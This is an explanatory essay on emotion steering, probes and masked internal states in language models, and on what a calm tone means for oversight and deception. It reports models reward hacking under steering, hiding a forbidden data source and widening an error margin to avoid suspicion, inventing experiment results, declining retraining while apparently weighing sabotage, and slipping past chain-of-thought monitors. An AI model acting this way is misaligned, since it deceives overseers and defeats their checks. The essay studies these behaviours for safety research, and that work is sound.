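
Gemma 4 is much harder to upset. In *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma* (2026), Dhoot and Shah found that its frustration still rose with repeated rejection, but stayed far below Gemma 3's, and it never deleted itself. They also replaced its replies in the first six turns with frustrated versions. Gemma 3 carried on in the same tone, while Gemma 4's frustration dropped sharply. It therefore seems able to do what Soligo and colleagues' trained model often could not, which is to recover from distress already in the conversation. (The two tests differ, since Soligo and colleagues cut the model off in the middle of a distressed reply.)

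Gemma 4 also writes out its reasoning before it replies, and Dhoot and Shah scored the two separately. The replies grew more frustrated over the conversation, but the reasoning stayed dispassionate and analytical. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, frustration rose in both together. The error bars were wide, so the difference may not hold up. If it does, Gemma 4's frustration looks more like mimicry than masking, because its replies express distress that doesn't appear in its reasoning. But the reasoning is also text, and a model can write calm reasoning for the same reasons it writes calm replies. Dhoot and Shah did not measure emotion in the activations, and they don't know what Google changed between the two versions.

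### Suppressing a thought and suppressing its expression

Gemma 3's breakdowns are so incoherent that Soligo and colleagues doubt it hides its emotions strategically. They warn that more capable models might learn to conceal an emotion and still act on it, particularly if the training also covers their visible reasoning. In the online discussion of the study, one reader said suppression works this way in people. Another disagreed, citing research in which people benefited from training to suppress negative thoughts.

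Research on training people to suppress unwanted thoughts is fairly encouraging. In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (Mamat and Anderson, 2023), 120 adults from 16 countries practised suppressing either fearful or neutral thoughts online for three days. The suppressed fears did not come back more strongly. Participants remembered them less well and found them less vivid and less frightening. They also reported less anxiety and depression after the training, and the improvement in depression was still present three months later. The review *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (2025) describes related experiments in which suppressing imagined fears made them less frightening, and suppressing memories of one's own immoral behaviour weakened the negative feelings attached to them.

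The psychologist Daniel Wegner held the opposing view, which *No sound is more distracting than the one you're trying not to hear* (2022) summarises. He argued that suppression involves two processes. One fills the mind with other things, and the other keeps checking for the unwanted thought, so it must keep some representation of that thought. When the distraction stops, the checking continues and the thought returns more often. Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024), in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, think therapists have been too wary of suppression, partly because of its association with discredited claims about recovering repressed memories.

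These results are consistent with Gross's finding that people who hid their disgust still felt it, because those people controlled only their faces. Mamat and Anderson's participants stopped the frightening thought itself, which is closer to turning one's attention away, an early step in Gross's sequence. Suppressing a thought can weaken an emotion by removing what the emotion is about, which hiding an expression doesn't do.

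Whether training against distressed language only hides distress or also reduces it depends partly on where a model reasons. Gemma 3 writes no separate reasoning, so a sentence such as "I keep failing at this" is both a sign of distress and something the model reads before it writes the next sentence. Removing the sentence removes a step in the model's reasoning, which is why hiding Gemma's earlier replies kept it calmer. To that extent, DPO is like learning not to dwell on a thought.

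Wegner's theory also suggests that a model might need an internal signal of its distress to hide that distress selectively. The negative readings in Soligo and colleagues' trained model fell even while it processed distressed text. This is modest evidence against such a signal in Gemma 3, although a readout based on emotional words could miss it. A model with a habit of writing calmly might not need the signal at all. Without it, the model couldn't selectively conceal distress, but rejection could still make it more likely to turn to the answer key.

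## How to test for a changed disposition

Training or steering can calm a model's language without changing its choices, so a study must record both to detect this. A better test starts with a situation that already affects the unsteered model, such as a coding task it keeps failing, and records the model's wording, its choices and an internal signal in the same runs. People who hold any of the three views could accept such a test if they agreed beforehand on what each view predicts. Several common mistakes can make steering seem to change a model's dispositions when it changes only the emotion displayed.

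### Misleading results

Using a probe along the steering vector to test for a changed disposition is circular, because steering directly changes the probe's reading. In *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026), which studied a model that processes images and text, a push along the probe's axis moved the probe's reading about 82 times as far as an equally long push in a direction the probe could not read. The paper concludes that the model's later computation uses the axis, but the probe's construction would produce a large ratio even if it did not.

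Reading a later layer does not solve the problem, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward. A researcher can instead build a second probe from different texts and remove the part of it that lies along the steering vector. Take the steering vector (3, 4) again, which becomes v̂ = (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length one, and suppose the second probe reads along r = (1, 0). The corrected direction is

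r′ = r − (r · v̂) v̂ = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

Adding any multiple of (3, 4) leaves this reading unchanged, since 0.64 × 3 − 0.48 × 4 = 0. If the reading still rises in a later layer, the model's own computation must have raised it. Even then, the signal may not influence behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore recommends testing readout and steering together.

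The texts used to build a probe can also mislead. A probe that separates "I am furious" from a neutral sentence may have detected anger or only the word "furious". *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 480 short texts designed to rule out the second possibility. Of these, 192 describe situations that evoke one of eight intense emotions, such as rage or grief, without naming it or using a close synonym. Another 192 retell the same scenes with nothing emotional at stake. In one pair, a father looks at the statement for his daughter's college fund. The emotional version shows a balance of zero and six withdrawals signed by his brother, and the neutral version shows that the balance has grown by four percent.

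The remaining texts are 48 milder emotional scenes and 48 vivid descriptions of subjects such as a lathe cutting brass, which test whether a probe responds to rich detail instead of emotion. A standard emotion classifier rated the intense scenes as more emotional than their neutral versions, but it named the right emotion for only 5.2% of the intense scenes, compared with 82.5% of texts containing emotion words. Language models did much better at the simpler task of detecting whether emotion was present. Keeman's earlier *Whether, Not Which* (2026) used 96 such scenes, and probes in six models separated emotional from neutral texts perfectly.

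Even without emotion words, the emotional scenes contain more words like "death" and "violations", and *World Properties without World Models* found that such words can be enough to identify an emotion. All of Keeman's scenes are also in the third person, so a probe built from them may detect that a father is angry without detecting anything about the assistant. The scenes are useful for building a probe, but the researcher should then check it on conversations where the model itself is failing or under threat.

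Strong steering can also damage the model, which may then cheat because it can no longer do the task. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a model between calm and stormy prose, found that the settings that scored as most effective on its probe also made the text less coherent. Researchers usually check for damage with general tests. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), for example, uses school mathematics problems and a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text. A more direct check in a cheating study would be to include coding tasks that the model can solve honestly and see whether it still solves them under steering.

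### What to record in each run

The test needs five measurements: the tone of the text, the model's report of its own state, its choices, its confidence in its answers, and an internal readout independent of the steering vector.

Steering can change the tone of a reply without changing the choice the model makes. In an example from *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), a model planning a group outing chose cafés, giving as its reason that it wanted a quiet afternoon after a busy few days. When steered towards impulsiveness, it still chose cafés but said it was "craving the freedom to wander". Rating the text would show a large effect, even though a count of choices would show none. The raters should not know which runs were steered.

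Self-report is the easiest measurement to collect, but it can miss a lot. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) steered three open models with a "pain" direction while they did neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The direction came from *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), where it was computed by taking the models' average activations on sentences about pain and subtracting their average activations on control sentences, such as those about fear and anger. At about the strength used in *The Pain Axis*, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports, even when the steering stayed on during the question. At a higher strength, unsteered models that read the steered answers recognised pain in 15% to 79% of them.

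The same direction strongly affected choices. Given a choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain vector, compared with 16% to 29% under a sadness vector of the same length. Tagliabue and colleagues had found that this model answered 69% of factual questions correctly with steering and 68.5% without it, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. They suggest that the pain vector disrupts the model's avoidance of harm more than it makes the model seek relief.

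Ferrara also found that the details of the choice strongly affect the results. When the alternative was a switch that did nothing, the version of the model without extra training deleted the photographs about as often under sadness as under pain. In another task, one button offered relief but deleted the user's files. Under the pain vector, the model pressed it in 67.3% of trials when its description came first and 9.4% when it came second. A test should therefore vary the order of the options and report the results for each order separately, because an average, here about 38%, would hide the effect of order. The options should also contain no emotional words.

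Confidence can reveal an effect too small to change the choice. A simple measure is the answer margin:

margin = log p(best answer) − log p(second-best answer)

The margin is 0.69 if the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, and 0 if they are equal. Every condition needs the same user feedback, because feedback can also change confidence. *U-Space* (2026) instead measures uncertainty from the activations two-thirds of the way up every model. Choosing this depth in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever layer gives the result they want.

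The internal readout is the hardest of the five to get right. Ferrara's probe separated pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy just before the model reported on itself. But the probe had learned to identify which vector Ferrara had added, so its accuracy shows that a trace of the vector survived, not that the model was in the state a painful situation would produce.

### Reading valence from J-space

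A more independent readout might come from the words that the model is ready to say. Soligo and colleagues looked for such words by applying Gemma's output step directly to each layer, but this method is less reliable in earlier layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a refinement called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the current token and at later ones, and averages this over a thousand prompts:

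J_ℓ = average of (change in final activation) / (small change in activation at layer ℓ)

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the output step gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Each token therefore has its own direction at each layer. J-space is the set of activations one can make by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, without subtracting any. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a model's activations.

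J-space is attractive for detecting masking because it can contain words that the model never writes. In Claude, for example, "panic" appeared there when the reply didn't mention it. A forum proposal uses this to measure valence. It counts words from two fixed lists among the ten highest-scoring words at each token of a prompt's opening, across a chosen range of layers:

valence = score for flourishing words − score for distress words

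The researchers wrote 1,260 prompts whose openings either reassured the model, threatened to replace it or did neither. In Gemma 3 4B, a threat to the model affected the distress score about 15 times as much as a mention of the user's bad mood. The valence measure identified the type of opening 74% of the time, while the model's own one-word report matched it 44% of the time. Two other models showed similar gaps.

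This is a promising start, but the researchers scored the measure against the type of sentence they had written, so it may detect a threat without the model being distressed by it. The difference had also largely disappeared by the last token of the prompt, just before the model would reply. To check causation, the researchers shifted the J-space scores along a valence direction, and valence changed more than it did when they used 200 random directions. But they had calculated valence from those same scores, so this check is circular too.

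J-space could also miss a hidden state, because it contains what the model can readily put into words. When researchers swapped only the J-space part of a concept, the new concept entered Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the rest, about 93% of the concept's representation, this happened in 5%. A state that affects choices but not reports, as Ferrara's pain direction seems to, might lie mostly outside J-space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the lens works mainly on single tokens and only in some layers.

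### Expression and internal state in compressed models

Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. A registered study, whose author published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, tested whether quantisation could change what a model expresses without changing its internal indicators, or the reverse. The study involved no steering, but its rule for identifying such a gap would suit a steering experiment well. One measure must change significantly, and any change in the other must be shown to fall within a small margin fixed in advance, because failing to detect a change is not enough to show that the measure stayed nearly the same.

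Qwen3-4B went through six turns of increasingly harsh rejection. Reducing its weights from 16 bits to 8 changed very little. At 4 bits, its judged frustration rose by 1.36 points, and its activations moved 0.53 units along a distress direction. The two measures moved together, so the study found no gap between them.

But agreement between the two measures does not prove that an internal change came first. When the author ran identical transcripts through the original model and the compressed 4-bit model, the compressed model's distress reading was only 0.138 higher, within the range for random directions. So most of the rise depended on text the compressed model had written itself, which could have raised both measures. The rise in frustration was also no longer significant after the author adjusted for longer and more repetitive replies.

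A steering study should include the same replay, with identical text in every condition. It also needs a situation that provokes enough emotion. In an earlier set of conversations, about three-quarters of the uncompressed model's replies scored zero for frustration, so the author had to write harsher conversations.

### Controls that isolate the vector's effect

The test should compare the emotion vector with random directions, to show how much steering in any direction changes the model. Matching the emotion vector's length may not be enough, because some directions change the output more than others. Ferrara rescaled random directions until they changed the next-token probabilities as much as the pain vector did, to within 3%. The test should also include meaningful but unrelated directions of equal size, such as Ferrara's vectors for bread and music.

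Another condition should steer the model only as far as it would move without steering. The researcher can measure how far ten failed attempts move an unsteered model along the "desperate" direction, then steer a model that has not failed by the same amount. Shih and colleagues' results suggest that this control could change the conclusion.

In a tone-only condition, another model rewrites the unsteered model's earlier messages to sound as desperate as the steered model's, without changing the facts, code or plans. The unsteered model then continues from the rewritten messages. Telling the model to sound desperate would be simpler, but the model might start playing a desperate character, which would change more than its tone.

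The last control removes the vector just before the model chooses. In one version, the model keeps its stored activations from the steered tokens. In the other, it rereads the same text from the beginning without steering. If cheating stays high in both, the text alone can explain it. If it stays high only in the first, the effect depends on something in the activations beyond the words. Zhu and Zhu steered the model only briefly, and their results fit either explanation. Ferrara used a similar comparison for self-reports.

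### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose we give a model coding tasks that it cannot complete honestly, with 200 runs in each of four conditions. The results below are invented.

| Arm | Runs with emotional wording | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20 (10%) | 30 (15%) |
| "Desperate" vector | 120 (60%) | 80 (40%) |
| Random direction with equal impact | 24 (12%) | 36 (18%) |
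| Tone only, no vector | 120 (60%) | 44 (22%) |

Steering raised cheating by 25 percentage points compared with no steering. To find the effect that remains after matching the tone, we subtract the tone-only rate:

0.40 − 0.22 = 0.18, or 18 points

The standard error of this difference is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 200) ≈ 0.045

and the 95% confidence interval is 18 ± 1.96 × 4.5, or roughly 9 to 27 points. Emotional wording alone would be a poor explanation for a difference of this size. The vector also beat the random direction by 22 points (13 to 31). Tone alone raised cheating by 7 points, but the interval runs from about −1 to 15, so it might have had no effect.

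The calculation assumes the runs are independent, which would be wrong if many runs shared a scenario. The researcher should use the same scenarios in every arm and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole scenarios, as Ferrara did for the button tasks.

The tone-only arm avoids the selection bias that could come from comparing only the runs that sounded composed. There would be 180 of those runs without steering and only 80 with it, and the two groups might differ in other ways. For instance, if steering made the model frantic mostly on the hardest tasks, the composed steered runs would come mostly from easier tasks.

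The 18-point estimate could still be too low. If reading its own frantic messages makes the model more desperate, the subtraction would remove part of the real effect. The estimate could also include the influence of unemotional sentences in the steered text, which the removal control would detect.

Testing natural-size steering would probably take many more runs. If the steering raised cheating from 15% to 20%, an experiment would need about 900 runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

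### What each view predicts

The hypothetical result would count against the idea that steering works only through emotional wording. It would not decide between the three views, because a vector might also make the words of the shortcut itself more likely. The other conditions are needed to tell the views apart.

| Test | Steering changes dispositions | Steering biases the output | Steering changes the character |
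|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating with tone matched | Still higher | Higher only if the vector favours the shortcut | Still higher |
| Other choices, such as asking for more time or accepting a bad bargain | Change as the emotion would lead one to expect | No consistent pattern | Change as that character would |
| Vector at natural size | Smaller effect in the same direction | Little or no effect | Possibly large, if the model is undecided between characters |
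| Prompt describes an assistant that asks for help when desperate | Cheating still rises | Cheating still rises if the vector favours the shortcut | Requests for help rise instead |

The second row is emotion research's closest equivalent to changing the next move in Shih and colleagues' state-tracking task. To meet Peiris's objection, researchers have to write down the choices they expect before seeing any results.

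If a vector of natural size failed to change the model's dispositions, that would not completely refute the view that steering can change them. A stronger vector could still do so while it was active, but that result would be poor evidence that the model's ordinary emotion representations do the same.

### What the design cannot show

No pattern in this table would show whether the model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* distinguishes a representation that influences behaviour from a subjective feeling and from an emotion that belongs to the system as an agent. For the last of these, it looks for states that track the system's own history and circumstances and that human emotion concepts learned from text can't fully explain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) likewise says that the J-space findings don't show whether Claude feels anything.

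Training a model to report its states would not settle the question either. Ferrara trained models to name injected vectors, and they did so correctly on every new task. But when Ferrara injected a sadness vector that Qwen2.5-7B had not been trained on, the model called it pain every time. It had learned to label particular vectors, not to describe its own state.

The five measurements also leave out some of the changes Goldenberg and Gross expect of an emotion, such as those in attention and decision speed. 200 runs are too few to rule out rare behaviour. If a steered model never cheated in them, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 1.5%.

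## What the gap means for deception and oversight

An overseer is a person or program that checks what a model is doing and can step in. Most overseers read the model's replies, and often the reasoning it writes first, for signs of trouble, including an agitated tone. If a model's internal state can influence its choices without showing in its wording, tone is an unreliable sign. This also raises the question of whether a model that sounds calm in such a state is deceiving anyone.

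### What the text shows in each case

A developer who steers or trains a model to change its emotions may change the emotion it displays, its state (whatever inside it influences its choices), both, or neither.

| State | Display | Example | What the tone suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | A "calm" vector makes the wording calmer, and the model cheats less | An improvement, which is correct |
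| Changed | Unchanged | A "desperate" vector makes the model cheat more, but it still sounds composed | No change, which is wrong |
| Unchanged | Changed | Training removes distressed wording, but repeated failure still makes the model cheat | An improvement, which is wrong |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The vector was too weak to do anything | No change, which is correct |

An overseer who judges a model only by its tone can't tell whether steering made it calmer or only made it sound calmer. If the tone doesn't change, she also can't tell whether steering failed or changed the model's choices without changing its wording. To distinguish these cases, she has to count the model's choices or measure something inside the model.

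A change in a model's state that doesn't show in its display can also be harmless. A model might stop cheating but keep complaining, and the overseer would then waste time on false alarms. That mistake is much less serious than trusting a model that seems calm but cheats.

A reader looking for panic would have missed the composed cheating that Sofroniew and colleagues saw under "desperate" steering, but one who checked the code could still have found the shortcut. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) draw a distinction in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that explains the difference. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, may reveal what it is doing for two reasons. The first is necessity. In a transformer, information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the tokens the model writes, so a long enough series of reasoning steps has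 to pass through the text. The second is propensity, since models often write down things they don't need to.

A model may have to write out the steps of a difficult plan to carry it out, but it doesn't have to write that it is desperate. Emotional wording therefore depends almost entirely on the model's propensity to write it, which makes tone one of the easiest things for its reasoning to lose. It is better to look for the plan itself, although some shortcuts are so simple that a model can take them without writing any reasoning.

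### Why calm after steering is weak evidence

In an unsteered model, a calm tone can be real evidence of honest work. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model cheats on 20% of tasks, and that it sounds calm in 40% of the runs where it cheats and 90% of the runs where it doesn't. Then

P(cheating, given a calm tone) = (0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%

Hearing a calm tone halves the probability of cheating. Now suppose the developer steers the model and changes only its tone, so that it sounds calm in 95% of the cheating runs and 98% of the honest ones:

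P(cheating, given a calm tone) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.98) = 0.19 / 0.974 ≈ 19.5%

The overseer has learned almost nothing from the model's tone, because the steering changed the tone directly. This is true even if the steering also made the model more honest, which she could check by counting how often it cheats.

Korbak and colleagues make a similar point about written reasoning in general. When a task doesn't require written reasoning, a monitor that reads it can still catch some misbehaviour. But harmless-looking reasoning isn't strong evidence that a model is safe, because the harmful reasoning may have taken place in the activations.

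### When masking is deception

On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally make them believe something false. A looser definition requires only that a system systematically produces false beliefs in others, which avoids questions about what a machine intends. Biologists use the word in much the same way. For example, birds leave a hoverfly alone because it has the yellow and black stripes of a wasp, even though the fly doesn't intend to mislead them.

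A developer might train a model to give calm replies rather than distressed ones. If the training removes the distressed state as well as the distressed wording, the calm replies mislead nobody and neither definition applies.

If the state remains and still affects the model's choices, the looser definition of deception may apply, depending on what readers conclude. "Let's try another approach" contains no claim about the model's state. But an overseer who has learned to treat calm as a good sign will regularly conclude that repeated failure hasn't affected the model, and she will be wrong. Someone who knows that the developer trained the tone has no reason to conclude this, much as airline passengers know that flight attendants smile as part of the job. So the same calm reply could deceive a customer without deceiving the developer.

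Under a stricter version of the looser definition, a behaviour is deceptive only if the false belief it produces helps explain why the behaviour exists, just as hoverflies have stripes partly because birds mistake them for wasps. Calm replies learned in training usually don't meet this condition, because the training rewards their wording regardless of what anyone concludes from it. They could meet it if human raters preferred calm replies for seeming to show that the model was coping.

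Under the traditional definition, the model would also have to use its calm wording to keep somebody from finding something out. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's report on how it tested the model) describes behaviour of this kind, though not about emotion. An early version of the model was told not to read certain database records, then saw the answer to its task in them by accident. It submitted the answer without saying where it came from. It also reasoned that the margin of error it reported should look "tight but not implausibly tight" and widened it, which had no use except to keep someone from becoming suspicious.

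A trained habit of sounding calm has no such purpose. Researchers could test for a purpose by changing the model's incentives, for example by telling it that its developers want to hear about frustration and will not penalise it for reporting any. Calm wording should then become less common if it served to hide something, and persist if it was only a habit. If the model began to report frustration, the result would still be ambiguous, because it might only be giving its developers what they had asked for.

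Internal signs of concealment are also inconclusive. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview about its own circumstances, features related to fake smiles and hidden struggle became active in some replies. (A feature is a direction in the model's activations that a separate network identifies and researchers label by the texts that activate it.) But these features were most active around phrases such as "performing contentment", so they may have reflected only what the sentence was about.

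Intent matters to an overseer mainly because it helps predict what else a model might hide. A habit of sounding calm hides distress and perhaps little else, while a model that conceals things on purpose might conceal anything its overseers would object to.

### The argument for visible expression

Sofroniew and colleagues think it is better for models to show their emotion representations than to learn to conceal them. They warn that training against emotional expression may leave the representations in place and teach the model to mask them. They call this "a form of learned deception" and worry that it could generalise to other behaviour.

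They offer this as a warning and did not test it. Evidence from Gemma for the first step, that the representations survive, is mixed. Its internal readings fell along with its distressed wording, but rejection may still have made it more likely to misbehave. The later steps are harder to establish. The model must learn to conceal, not just to adopt a tone, and must then conceal other things too. Marks and colleagues worry that such training could select a character with something to hide, which suggests one way this could happen.

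The closest evidence comes from work on how training affects a model's visible reasoning. Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding the final answer, so the reasoning can contain things that the training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues fear that developers will lose the ability to see such intentions if they train the reasoning to be shorter, follow a certain style or leave out offensive content. They cite Bowen Baker and others (2025) to suggest that such training could make the reasoning a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.

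Training the reply to please people may also change the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights usually produce both. For example, a developer who trains only the replies to sound calm may get calmer reasoning too, which would make the reasoning a less informative record. Human raters who see the reasoning may also reward a pleasant tone there without meaning to.

A newer result is more relevant to emotional tone. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) found that training models on mathematical reasoning rewritten in the style of various personas made them harder to monitor, even though they weren't trained to hide anything. Prompts asking for transparency undid the effect in several settings. A persona is largely a matter of style, so a developer who trained a model to reason in a serene voice might accidentally make it harder to monitor.

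These results support part of the argument for visible expression, that training the style of a model's text can make the text reveal less. They don't show that a model trained to sound calm becomes more deceptive in general, and a model may reveal less without any purpose in doing so.

Recent models also differ in how well they can control their visible reasoning. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic measured how often the model obeyed instructions about its reasoning, such as not to mention a particular word. It obeyed them more reliably than earlier Claude models except Mythos Preview. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model is harder to monitor. The evidence does seem weak, because following an instruction about one's reasoning is different from choosing to leave something out.

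Developers could test for this kind of loss when they train a model to be calmer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes easy-to-run measures of legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains what someone would need to reach the answer). Comparing these measures before and after the training would show whether calmer reasoning had also become less complete. But neither would show whether the model had stopped mentioning a state that still affected its choices, because reasoning can be clear and complete without mentioning frustration.

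### The costs of letting models express distress

Visible distress also causes problems. Gemma's distressed replies led to further distress, and Jhaveri and colleagues found that versions trained to be calmer also misbehaved less. Korbak and colleagues accept that training a model's reasoning could sometimes make the model safer, perhaps by enough to justify making it slightly harder to monitor. Developers can therefore have good reasons to train a model to be calmer, provided they measure its choices and don't treat its calmer tone as evidence that the training worked.

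Visible expression is also informative only if training didn't produce it. Rewarding a model for reporting frustration would spoil the evidence just as surely as punishing it would. When Anthropic interviewed versions of Mythos 5.1 during training, the model objected to any training that would push it towards particular claims about its emotions. "It corrupts exactly the evidence you say you're trying to gather here," it said. (That answer may itself come from training. Anthropic suspects that the model's doubts about its self-reports come from discussions of the problem in its training data.)

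Anthropic also found cases in an early version of Mythos 5.1 where the model gave introspective answers while its activations represented them as a rehearsed performance. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, the blogger Mowshowitz had complained that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, answered questions about its welfare as if someone had trained it on how to answer them. The advice to let models express their states is therefore hard to follow, because a developer has to avoid training that expression in either direction while still training the character that expresses them.

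### Emotion probes in system cards

Anthropic's 2026 system cards show how a developer can look for a gap between a model's internal state and the emotion it displays. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote 450 questions about the model's situation, such as how it felt about a conversation ending. Anthropic then measured emotion in the replies both with probes on the model's activations and with a language model that judged the text.

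The two measures agreed only moderately. Their correlation was 0.46 for valence and 0.18 for calm, the weakest of all. Squared, these correlations mean that the measures shared about 21% of their variation for valence and 3% for calm. How calm the model sounded in these replies was therefore a very poor predictor of the calm probe's reading. Part of the disagreement must come from error in the probes and the judge, and the correlations would probably be higher over a wider range of emotional situations.

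In some replies, the probes picked up negative emotion that the judge did not. In most of these, the model described an emotion without expressing it. In one, it wrote of "something that functions like resistance" and said this was not quite distress. The judge gave the reply 1.2 out of 10 for expressed emotion, while the probe reading for concepts related to depression was two standard deviations above its average. The high reading could reflect a hidden state, but a probe built from stories about emotions might also respond to any discussion of them.

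By June 2026 Anthropic was using such probes much more widely. For most of the later stages of training Claude Mythos 5, it ran probes for emotions, dishonesty, reward hacking and other concerns on every transcript. Another Claude model sorted the transcripts with the highest readings, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in the training tasks as a result, but it never used the readings as a direct training signal. This matters because a model trained to produce low readings for desperation might learn to do so without becoming any less inclined to cheat, and then neither the probe nor the model's text would be a reliable way to detect that inclination.

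The probes found cases where the model's text and activations seemed to differ. An anxiety probe flagged a conversation in which the model's reasoning was sympathetic towards a hostile user, while its activations represented the user as abusive. A boredom probe flagged a coding task in which the model had found the finished solution in the project's history and used it without telling the user. Nobody had expected boredom to be a sign of reward hacking. An emotion probe can evidently help detect problems even when the emotion it is named after doesn't explain what the model did.

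To investigate such cases, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into short text descriptions. In one simulated conversation, an investigator asked Mythos 5 whether it would consent to retraining. It declined in a measured tone and said it would not sabotage anything, but the descriptions of the same passage included "weighing sabotage". Anthropic treats this result cautiously because the tool can invent details, and a conversation about retraining an unwilling model might prompt it to mention sabotage anyway. The model's behaviour showed no sign of sabotage.

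Anthropic also compared the probes with the model's ratings of its own feelings in welfare interviews. Higher readings for "refreshed" went with more positive ratings (correlation 0.40), and higher readings for "exasperated" went with more negative ones (correlation −0.37). Anthropic looked at the interviews where the ratings and the probes differed most and found no clear case of the model suppressing an internal state. But it says it can't be confident of this without a better understanding of how functional emotions relate to self-reports.

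The welfare assessment of Mythos 5.1 three months later has no separate part on emotion probes. Anthropic relied on interviews, the model's choices between tasks and judgements of the emotion in its text. Elsewhere in the card, it did examine activations, again with the natural language autoencoder. In one coding session, an early version of the model reported that its new computer opponent for a game "wins decisively" in test runs. The model could not run the game, and the descriptions of its activations at that point included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The tone of the report would not have revealed this. Without some check on the activations, good scores for mood in a welfare assessment could come from a settled model or from one that has learned to sound settled.

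### When state and display agree

Even a perfect probe would reveal only what state a model is in. If steering or training succeeds completely, the state and the display change together, so there is no mismatch to detect even if the new state is a bad one.

When Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview towards "peaceful", the model took destructive actions more often and wrote less reasoning before it acted. An overseer would therefore have had less reasoning to check when destructive actions were more likely. Vectors for paranoia and for traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effects. The finding covers one kind of mistake in one model, so it doesn't justify making models paranoid, but it is a reason to judge a state by the choices that follow from it rather than by how pleasant its name sounds.

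Relief can mislead in the same way. In another session, Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that could not be proved as stated. Its "desperate" reading climbed as the attempts failed, and it wrote "ugh" and "I'm stuck". The reading dropped when the model decided to prove only a trivial special case, then rose again when it briefly doubted that this would work. Towards the end, its "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose, and it confidently presented a proof that was wrong. A monitor that compared the model's state with its display would have found that they matched for most of the session, including at the end, when the proof most needed checking.
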